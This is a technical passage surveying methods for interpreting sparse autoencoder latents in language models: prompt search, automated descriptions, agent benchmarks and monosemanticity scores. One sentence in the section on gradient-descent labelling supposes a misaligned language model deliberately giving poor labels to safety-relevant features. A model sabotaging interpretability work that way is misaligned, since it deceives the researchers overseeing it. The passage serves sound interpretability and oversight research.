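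De Schamphelaere and colleagues also developed an alternative that does its optimization in advance. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction in the residual stream, and rewarded it when the text produced an activation close to that direction. After training, it can write 64 texts for a new direction in about 3 seconds of GPU time, whereas a GCG search takes 275 seconds and an EPO search takes 932 seconds.

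The text writer produced eight texts for each of 512 latents from an autoencoder that it had not seen in training. The best of the eight made the latent fire 89 per cent of the time, and it beat the best passage from 10 million tokens of corpus text 31 per cent of the time. GCG was not run on these latents. In an earlier test with different latents and an earlier version of the writer, GCG achieved higher cosine similarity than the writer. It is therefore still an open question whether gradient search beats corpus passages for single latents in models of this size.

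### Which latents are hard

Cardoso and colleagues measure how hard a latent is by how slowly GCG makes progress on it:

H = 1 / (average of f / f_max)

Here f is the activation, f_max is the highest activation in the corpus, and the average covers every step of all six searches. If the average activation is a quarter of the corpus maximum, H is 4. H is close to 1 for a latent on which GCG quickly matches the corpus maximum. By this measure, latents in later layers tend to be harder for GCG.

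Cardoso and colleagues suggest two reasons why a search fails. Some latents respond to a single rare token, so the search may have almost no signal to follow until that token appears in the prompt. Latents also overlap, so a prompt about something else can activate the target latent slightly. The search may then keep improving that unrelated prompt and never find the concept.

In ContextBench, EPO had its smallest advantage over the corpus on latents with few trigger words, and a larger one on latents that respond to many related words. A small advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed, because if a latent responds to one common word, the corpus already contains nearly ideal examples and there is little left to improve.

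The tests on Qwen3.6-27B point to rarity and structure as further sources of difficulty. De Schamphelaere and colleagues divided the 512 latents into four equal groups by how often they fire. The best of eight texts activated the latents in the rarest group 62 per cent of the time, compared with 97 or 98 per cent in the other three. In a larger sample of 1,953 latents, they also recorded what kind of pattern each latent responds to. The table shows how often none of the eight texts made the latent fire:

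| What the latent responds to | Failures (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A topic | 1.6 |
| A word | 4.5 |
| A named entity | 14.2 |
| A position in a list or table | 25.2 |
| Numbers | 27.3 |
| A copy of earlier text | 34.4 |
| A fixed template | 37.7 |

Most of these latents do activate on some text. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a language model 16 corpus passages for each latent, it wrote text that activated latents in the rarest group 84.5 per cent of the time. The trained writer received only the latent's direction, which apparently does not carry enough information about the structure of the surrounding text.

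A gradient search might do better on these latents, because it tests every change on the model. But a prompt of ten tokens has little room for a table or a repeated passage. If a latent seems to depend on structure, it makes sense to start the search from a longer prompt, taken from a corpus passage that already activates it.

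## Turning the evidence into a one-concept description

Gradient search and corpus scans produce examples, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. Several descriptions usually fit the same set. If the passages that activate a latent most strongly all contain locks in computer code, the latent might respond to the word "lock", to locks of any kind, or to code that stops parallel processes from interfering with each other. Telling these possibilities apart requires testing the latent on new text.

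### Choosing the examples

The choice of examples affects how broad the description is. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline in which a language model reads 40 short passages that activate a latent and describes what they share. Descriptions based on only the strongest passages were specific but missed much of the text that activated the latent. Drawing passages evenly from ten bands of activation strength made some descriptions too broad to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compromises by using up to ten top passages plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

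A workable procedure that combines optimized prompts with corpus passages is:

1. Take the best prompt from each of five to ten independent searches. Ignore any token whose replacement leaves the activation unchanged.
2. Add about ten top corpus passages and five from each quarter of the activation range.
3. Write at least two descriptions that fit all of these examples.
4. For each description, write new text that fits it, and near misses that change one element.
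5. Run the model on the new text, drop the descriptions that predicted wrongly, and revise the rest.

Optimized prompts sometimes contain an element that appears in no corpus passage, as with the historical celebrities in ContextBench. Testing the feature on a fluent sentence that contains that element and little else will show whether the element affects the feature's activation.

### Testing a draft with near misses

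Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated the last three steps in *SAGE*. They gave GPT-5 the ten passages that activated a latent most strongly and had it propose four descriptions. GPT-5 then wrote a test text for each description, received the latent's activation on that text, and accepted, rejected or revised the description.

One of their latents, in Gemma 2 2B, fired on locking code in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Neuronpedia described another latent, in Qwen3-4B, as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". In tests, it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the final description covers only "can't".

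Text generated from the tested descriptions activated the latent more often than text generated from Neuronpedia's, in all 12 combinations of model and layer. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was 67 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for Neuronpedia's descriptions. The improvement in predicting which existing texts activate the latent was mostly much smaller. Each result comes from only ten latents, and SAGE's loop already selects descriptions by whether text generated from them activates the latent.

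Near misses matter because random text is too easy to exclude. Almost any description of the "can't" latent would correctly exclude a recipe with no contractions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automated descriptions tend to be too broad, and that inactive sentences similar to the activating ones expose this better than random text does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses another kind of near miss, text that activates a latent with a similar decoder direction but not the target.

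### Common errors in automated descriptions

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of automated description at about $200 per million latents. EleutherAI, the research group behind their pipeline, found the results similar to descriptions written by people. But many of the automated descriptions are wrong, and some latents may have no good description.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected descriptions by three language models for each of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B and asked three experts to sort them. The experts looked for descriptions that missed either a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, or the context, such as topic or tone, and for latents whose examples had no coherent pattern. They classed 45 to 51 per cent of the latents as well described and 43 to 46 per cent as having no pattern.

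Those shares are rough because each expert gave a final label to only about a hundred latents, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. The extended labels matched a more careful set poorly, with F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own labels.

The order in which people read the evidence also mattered. One expert read the examples only after seeing the phrases the language models agreed on, and later had to reverse three judgments. In one case, the expert rejected the phrase "missing" after finding few matches, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The other two experts read the examples first and had no such reversals. It therefore makes sense to write a description before looking at anyone else's.

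A description can also be accurate but hide a gap in what the latent fires on. One latent fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired on "state". Only after comparing the two did an expert notice that the first latent did not fire on "state". This looks like the absorption described earlier. Reading the examples of neighbouring latents is a simple way to look for it.

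Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. More input examples would not help much in describing this latent.

### Finding the label by gradient descent

Gradient descent can also search for the description itself. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Julian Schulz and Seamus Fallows use it to look for a one-token label that lets a language model predict where a feature is active. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, reads a sentence, one word from it and a candidate label, and judges whether the word is an example of the labelled concept, which is easier than proposing a label.

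As in the token-blending searches for prompts, the search adjusts a set of weights p over the vocabulary, and the evaluator receives the blend as its label. The loss has three terms:

L = L_acc + λ₁ L_ent + λ₂ L_KL

L_acc = −(1/n) Σₜ [f(t) log m(t, p) + (1 − f(t)) log(1 − m(t, p))]

L_ent = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

L_KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here f(t) is 1 if the feature is active on token t and 0 otherwise, and m(t, p) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a match. The accuracy term L_acc rewards correct predictions. The entropy term L_ent pushes the weight onto one token, because a blend of "dog", "horse" and "rabbit" might predict an animal feature well but would not be readable as a label. The third term penalises tokens with low probability under q, the evaluator's own prediction for that place in its prompt.

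The search took about 500 steps to find "animal" for a feature active on animals. It also found "number" for a feature active on digits and number words, "mamm" for one active on mammals, and "中文" ("Chinese") for one active on Chinese text.

The method failed on palindromes because the evaluator could not recognise them even with the correct label. It also labelled the mammal feature "animal" when the training text contained few other animals. This happened because half of each batch came from active tokens and half from inactive ones. If 2 per cent of the inactive tokens are birds or fish, "animal" is wrong on only 1 per cent of the batch, so its loss is almost the same as that of "mammal". The error rises to 25 per cent of the batch if half of the inactive tokens are birds or fish. Adding more animals other than mammals to the text fixed the problem.

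Schulz and Fallows call their work a proof of concept. They tested on-off features they had constructed themselves, not real autoencoder latents, and tuned the settings for each case. Few latents have a one-word description, and each label needs its own optimization. Schulz and Fallows suggest the method could help if a misaligned language model deliberately gave poor labels to safety-relevant features, though it would still depend on the evaluator to classify words honestly.

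### Training a model on activation feedback

SAEExplainer keeps a language model as the writer but trains it on whether its descriptions work. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start with a copy of the model under study, in its chat version. They add the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the activation already there, and train the copy to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions. The next stage uses new latents:

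1. Sample six descriptions of a latent.
2. Have another language model write four short texts from each description.
3. Score each description by the highest activation that its texts produce.
4. Pair the best description with one that scored at least 15 per cent lower, and train the explainer to prefer the best one.

A second round repeats this with descriptions from the improved explainer. For the evaluation, a language model wrote ten sentences from each description. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that activated the latent above half its recorded maximum, for 300 unseen latents per layer. The first three columns are for Neuronpedia descriptions written by different models.

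| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer did best in every layer, but at least four in ten of its sentences still failed. This measure is also close to the training reward, so a test with people is more independent. Three annotators read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent. They were right on an average of 43.7 of 50 latents with SAEExplainer's descriptions, compared with 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Guessing would give an average of 25.

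A common error is to describe a latent too broadly. Neuronpedia described one Gemma latent as responding to web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about an HTML template did not activate it. SAEExplainer described the same latent as responding to the Dart programming language and its core library. A sentence written from that description produced an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

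GPT-5 described the other latent, in Llama 3.1 8B, as representing third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". This was plausible but wrong, since an ordinary sentence with such verbs produced no activation. SAEExplainer described the latent as representing film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three invented titles produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. Because that sentence contained both the word and film titles, the test doesn't show whether the latent needs the titles.

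Training for high activation can make descriptions too narrow. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate descriptions from two to ten, more of the resulting sentences activated the latent, but the descriptions became worse at identifying its effect on the model's output. For a latent about ships, the first-stage description mentioned naval ships and their specifications, and none of the sentences generated from it activated the latent. The final description specified the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all ten of its sentences activated the latent. This is good evidence that such text is enough to activate the latent, but text about French warships might activate it too, so the near misses should include text just outside the description.

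The explainer and the model under study need activations of the same size, so He and colleagues use copies of the same model for both. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a similar explainer in *SAEVerbalizer* and report that a small adapter lets it explain latents from other language models.

### Descriptions in a fixed notation

Free text makes it easy to leave the boundary of a concept vague. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a small formal language instead:

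| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Words for one kind of thing | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | Another component, in one setting only | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

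Components can follow one another, so `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` covers "expects to" and "expected to". Changing one component gives a near miss, such as "hoped to" or "expected that".

On latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. Given different samples of a latent's examples, GPT-4o mini produced an identical description 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0 per cent for the two standard methods.

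In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of latents and, for each, wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with the notation than with ordinary descriptions on 9 of 12 latents. Extra detail in the ordinary descriptions sometimes misled them. One description of the "expected to" latent mentioned anticipation, so a participant wrongly thought that a sentence quoting the phrase would not activate it.

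Short descriptions can leave out too much. For a latent that responds to days of the week within full sentences, the description `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The notation also doesn't help with latents that mix many concepts, whose descriptions become long lists of unrelated symbols.

### Starting from a concept

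Often the researcher has a concept in mind and wants the latent for it. The usual method compares activations on texts with and without the concept:

score of latent j = (average of fⱼ on texts with the concept) − (average of fⱼ on texts without it)

The result depends heavily on the second set of texts. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, give measurements for two candidate latents for cats in Gemma 2 9B:

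| Text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about a pet cat | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.0 | 1.3 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.5 | 0 |

Candidate A, which detects the letters "cat", scores 32.9 and candidate B scores 31.0 when the comparison texts activate neither latent. When the other two phrases are the comparison, A scores −1.4 and B scores 30.3.

Abstract concepts carry the same risk, because certain words tend to accompany them. Step-by-step reasoning contains many stock phrases, so a latent for those phrases would score well as a "reasoning" latent. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting such cue words into other text and having a language model look for counterexamples. A version of the study titled *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language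 Models?* concludes that sparse codes can favour simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning. Gradient ascent on the chosen latent is another check, since a resulting prompt full of stock phrases but no reasoning would suggest that the latent detects the phrases.

SAEScientist-Bench measures how well AI agents carry out the whole task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents. It writes test texts, sees which latents they activate, and submits one latent. Ten agents attempted each of the 20 tasks three times.

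Tan and colleagues score the submitted latent in three ways. The rank score compares how prominent it is among all active latents with the prominence of a latent that experts chose, which scores 100 by definition. Selectivity measures how well the latent separates eight texts that express the concept from twelve that do not, eight of which are near misses. Steering measures how much of the concept appears in the model's output when the latent's direction is added. The table shows some of the results:

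| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but reached only about half the experts' steering score. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they chose their latents using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw.

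More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and averaged 59.6 points. Some of the worst errors came from misreading good experiments. Claude Opus 5 used the text "Copycat killer" to rule out a latent for the letters "cat", but in a Portuguese task it submitted a latent that had just scored 3.8 on a Portuguese passage and 4.5 on the English translation. GLM-5.2, looking for clinical symptoms, found that its candidate reached 70.3 on a patient history with no symptoms, but it dismissed the reading as negligible and submitted the latent.

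The experts' choices are also open to question. Their latent for Portuguese reached 33.7 on an English passage about the language, but only 21.0 on a Portuguese passage. It got a perfect selectivity score despite a narrow gap between its weakest Portuguese text, at 14.4, and its strongest comparison text, at 13.0. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a latent that reached only 7.0 on the Portuguese passage but 0 on the English one. It got 4 points for rank because it fires weakly, but it steered the model slightly better than the experts' latent did, with 88.8 points against 85.0. Sol's latent is the better match if the concept is text written in Portuguese, and the experts' latent may be better if the concept includes discussion of the language. A researcher should decide which concept to look for, and choose near misses to match, before starting the search.

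## Measuring monosemanticity

A latent with a convincing description can still fire on text that the description doesn't cover. Two numbers measure how well a latent matches a concept. Specificity, which statisticians call precision, is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires.

Monosemanticity in the strict sense requires only specificity. A latent that fires on half of all mentions of watermelons, and on nothing else, is monosemantic. But it misses the other half, so a latent used as a detector also needs sensitivity.

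### A worked example

Suppose a latent seems to represent ships, and someone labels a million tokens by hand, of which 1,000 are about ships. These invented counts show how the latent behaves:

| Activation | About ships | Not about ships | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| 4 to 8 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| Above 0 and below 4 | 170 | 530 | 24% |
| 0 | 400 | 998,400 | – |

This latent's specificity for ships is 50 per cent, since 600 of its 1,200 activations are on ship tokens. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent, since it fires on 600 of the 1,000 ship tokens. Ignoring activations below 4 raises specificity to 86 per cent but lowers sensitivity to 43 per cent. A person who read only the 200 strongest activations would call this a ship latent with a few errors.

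Weak activations also contribute less to the reconstruction, so weighting each one by its strength can make sense. If typical values in the three active bands are 10, 6 and 2, ships account for 71 per cent of the total activation.

Plain accuracy is useless here because a latent that never fired would match the labels on 99.9 per cent of tokens, just as this latent does.

Real latents show the same pattern. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues found is purest at its strongest activations, but its sensitivity is limited because it doesn't fire on every apostrophe.

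Such a table requires a known concept and reliable labels. In very small networks trained on artificial data, researchers know the true features and can measure purity directly. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron with a response of 3 to one feature and 1 to another scores 0.75, and a perfectly monosemantic neuron scores 1. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so every measure of monosemanticity for its latents is a substitute for this ratio.

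The substitute measures of monosemanticity don't all measure the same thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. It argues that only two of the five define monosemanticity: the unit must match a single causally relevant variable in the model, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. On that view, tests based only on inputs can support a claim of monosemanticity but cannot establish it.

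### Human ratings

The simplest method is to show people the passages that activate a latent and have them rate how consistent the passages are. Anthropic's early studies used human ratings, and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reproduces a later five-point scale. On this scale, 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, 3 a clear pattern with quite a few exceptions, and 1 no visible pattern. The raters scored 100 random latents without knowing which of two autoencoders each came from, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two.

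*Llama Scope* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate 768 latents on the same scale, based on the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly. About 10 per cent got the lowest score, and a manual check of some of the latents gave similar results.

Rating top passages is quick, but it would miss everything below the first row of the ship table. It also doesn't measure sensitivity, because the rater never sees text on which the latent was inactive. The BERT study showed that people find patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

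### Predicting activations from a description

Another approach tests whether a description lets a language model predict where the latent fires. The main versions differ in what the model has to predict:

| Test | Task for the language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent | How well the answers separate active from inactive passages |
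| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent | The same, for marked tokens |
| Purity | Label how well each passage fits the concept | Average precision when activation strength ranks the passages |

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. It takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues developed detection and fuzzing as alternatives that take less compute. They reasoned that a latent is inactive on almost every token, so most of the information lies in whether it fires at all. Both methods need only a short answer for each passage, which makes it practical to test weak activations as well as strong ones.

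Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. A description that names the right kind of passage but the wrong token can still score well on detection, while one that names the right token but omits the context it needs can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Using both tests helps show which part of a description is wrong.

All of these scores depend on both the description and the latent, so a low score may just mean that the language model described a good latent badly.

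A high score can also mislead if the test passages are poorly chosen. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, but on only 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 100 passages of 32 tokens each would contain neither trigger about 73 per cent of the time. A description that mentioned only Socrates would then appear perfectly accurate.

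In their alternative, DAME, a language model reads a description of the latent and ranks three passages by how strongly they should activate it. One passage has low activation, one medium and one high. The score is the share of trials in which the model gets the whole order right, so guessing would give 17 per cent. In a test with 80 artificial features, DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 than one that swapped high and medium activations. Tests based only on whether the feature fired did so for at most 22.

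Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8 per cent on average, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small and was not significant for JumpReLU autoencoders, but it suggests that the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction tend to be harder to describe, so an average over all latents can slightly overstate how interpretable an autoencoder is.

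### How stable the scores are

Description-based scores also depend on arbitrary choices in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing the corpus, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. When Pythia-160M latents were scored by simulation, the random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

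Reliability here is the share of the variance that reflects stable differences between latents. When only the wording of the description changed, reliability was 0.82 to 0.93 for simulation and detection but 0.24 to 0.27 for fuzzing. When the sample of passages changed, reliability was low for every test, and no higher than 0.18 for detection, the most stable test overall.

Averages were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. However, the ten latents that scored best on detection in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A published score may therefore be useful for judging a dictionary but of little use for judging a particular latent.

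The evidence on fuzzing's reliability conflicts. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that fuzzing scores correlated at 0.77 with human performance on a different test, compared with 0.48 for detection scores. A score that was mostly noise could not correlate that strongly, so fuzzing must be more reliable in some set-ups than in others. Anyone who relies on either score for a single latent should repeat the test with new passages to check that the result holds.

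### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose removed the description. In their intruder test, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates a different latent instead. The test highlights the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The latent's score is how often the judge identifies the intruder, and guessing gives 20 per cent.

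Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 64 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the four passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can do most of the scoring.

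The four activating passages always come from the same tenth of the activation range, so strong and weak activations can be compared. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still clearly above chance. The weak activations of these latents are therefore not just noise, even if they are less consistently tied to a single concept.

In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. If a latent only marked whether one concept was present, passages that activated it strongly and weakly should look alike. Most latents can't work this way, because Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four of the strongest 51 per cent of the time, when chance is 20 per cent. They don't look like simple intensity scales either, because the model did worse than chance at finding a strong passage among four weak ones.

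The intruder test is better at identifying incoherent latents than latents with two clear meanings. Take a latent that fires equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles, and a judge who looks for the odd one out. The four activating passages divide as follows:

| Split between the two concepts | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1/8 | 100% |
| 3 and 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
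| 2 and 2 | 3/8 | 100% |

The expected score is 75 per cent, which is higher than the human average for real latents. If Los Angeles accounts for only one activation in twenty, the score rises to 91 per cent. A high intruder score should therefore be followed by a check for a second meaning, such as reading a larger sample of passages and grouping them by topic.

Paulo and Belrose also developed a faster test that does not use a language model as a judge. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the test measures whether passages that activate a feature lie closer to one another than to other passages. The test's scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores when the embedding model was fine-tuned for the task, and at 0.42 when it was not.

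### Testing sensitivity with new text

None of these tests gives a good estimate of sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures it by giving 15 passages that activate a latent to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. The prompt contains no description of the latent because, in early tests, adding one made the new text less likely to activate it.

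Among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, drawn from a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million latents, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. So about 6 per cent of the latents that scored highly on the usual measure failed to activate on at least half of the similar passages.

Poor imitation alone does not explain why some of the new passages failed to activate the latent. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of these passages as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of real examples.

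Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. That fits with the greater splitting and absorption in wide dictionaries.

The method probably overestimates sensitivity for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 per cent of the latents in the widest dictionaries, because those latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. The test can also miss systematic gaps in what a latent detects. If a "starts with S" latent never fires on "short", its examples will not include that word, so the imitations may not include it either.

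### Scores for labelled concepts

If labelled texts are available, a researcher can measure how well single latents match the labels. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which combines three quantities:

- a₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent at classifying the texts.
- a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after removing that one.
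- cᵢ is the accuracy of a classifier that uses more latents as i increases, starting from the best one.

The score for a concept is

local = 2(a₀ − a₁)

global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − a₀)

score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

The local term is high if no other latent can replace the best one. The factor of 2 gives this term a maximum of 1 when random guessing is right half the time. The global term is high if adding more latents barely helps.

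For example, take 100 invented messages, half of them toxic. The best latent classifies 90 correctly. Without it, the next best gets 60. Classifiers of increasing size get 90, 93, 95 and 96. Then

local = 2 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.60

global = 1 − (0 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.06)/4 = 0.965

score = 0.90 × (0.60 + 0.965)/2 ≈ 0.70

Suppose the dictionary also contains a near copy of the best latent, the copy classifies 88 messages correctly, and nothing else changes. The local term falls to 0.04 and the score to 0.45, although the best latent responds to the same messages as before. The score therefore measures whether a concept is confined to one latent, which is different from whether that latent responds only to that concept. It also can't detect meanings that are missing from the labelled texts. If the toxicity latent also fired on recipes, its score would not change unless the data included recipes.

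Härle and colleagues report an average score of 0.27 for an ordinary autoencoder on toxicity, Shakespearean style and private information. An autoencoder they trained with labels for these concepts scored 0.52. It reserves one latent for each concept and learns to activate that latent when the concept is present, so some improvement is unsurprising. Still, the result shows that labels can help when the concepts of interest are known in advance.

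Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead compare the full range of a unit's activations on each concept. Let pᵢ be the distribution of its activations on texts about concept i, M the average of the k distributions, and H the entropy in bits. The separability score is

D = √[(H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k]

The Jensen-Shannon distance between a unit's activation distributions on texts about two concepts is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A unit that fires on 90 per cent of texts about one concept and 10 per cent of texts about the other, always at the same strength, scores 0.73.

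On news articles in four categories, the average score was 0.366 for Gemma 2 2B's own units, 0.650 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and 0.709 for one with 65,000. The order was the same on all five datasets.

However, a unit that always fires at 5 on sport and at 10 on business gets a perfect score, even though it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they regard a unit as potentially monosemantic if its activation reveals which concept is present, which is different from responding to only one concept. They also assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A latent that fires on a single article would therefore score 1, so part of the advantage of wide dictionaries may come from latents that fire rarely.

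### Similarity between the inputs

The MonoSemanticity score needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) developed it for models that process images, where it measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m. With aₙ as the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

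MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums cover all pairs of different images. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that would give tiny scores to units that fire on few images. The reported scores of up to 1.00 only make sense with the division shown here.

Suppose two photos of koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and a photo of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each. A unit with an activation of 1 on each koala photo and 0.2 on the ruler photo scores 0.67. If its activation on the ruler photo is also 1, it scores 0.37.

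In a study with 1,000 questions, people saw the images that most activated each of two units and chose the more focused set. Their choices matched the monosemanticity score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 93.5 per cent when the two scores were furthest apart but only 55.7 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in score don't reliably predict which set people will find more focused.

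The score also depends on the image encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 with the CLIP encoder and 0.07 with DINOv3. A unit that fired equally on everything would score about 0.52 with CLIP, so scores from different encoders are not comparable.

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the encoder by comparing which other latents are active. For each pair of images that activate a latent, they divide the number of latents active on both by the number active on either, then average over pairs. This measure would underrate a latent for something that occurs in many settings, because the other active latents would vary between images.

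Neither similarity score has an established version for text. Embedding whole passages would mainly capture their topics, so a latent that fires only on the word "the" would look polysemantic.

### What SAEBench adds

Many papers on new autoencoders report only the L0 and the reconstruction error. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combine these figures with seven other evaluations:

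| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict which passages activate a latent |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents have gaps that other latents fill |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can classify text by language, profession, topic and so on |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for one concept, such as gender, corrects a biased classifier of another, such as profession |
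| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves classifiers for other concepts intact |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change the country the model assigns to Paris but not the language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

Reconstruction and sparsity can't replace these tests, because an autoencoder can improve on both without becoming easier to interpret. Absorption, for example, lowers the L0 and leaves the reconstruction intact, but it makes general latents fail to activate on some inputs that fit their concept.

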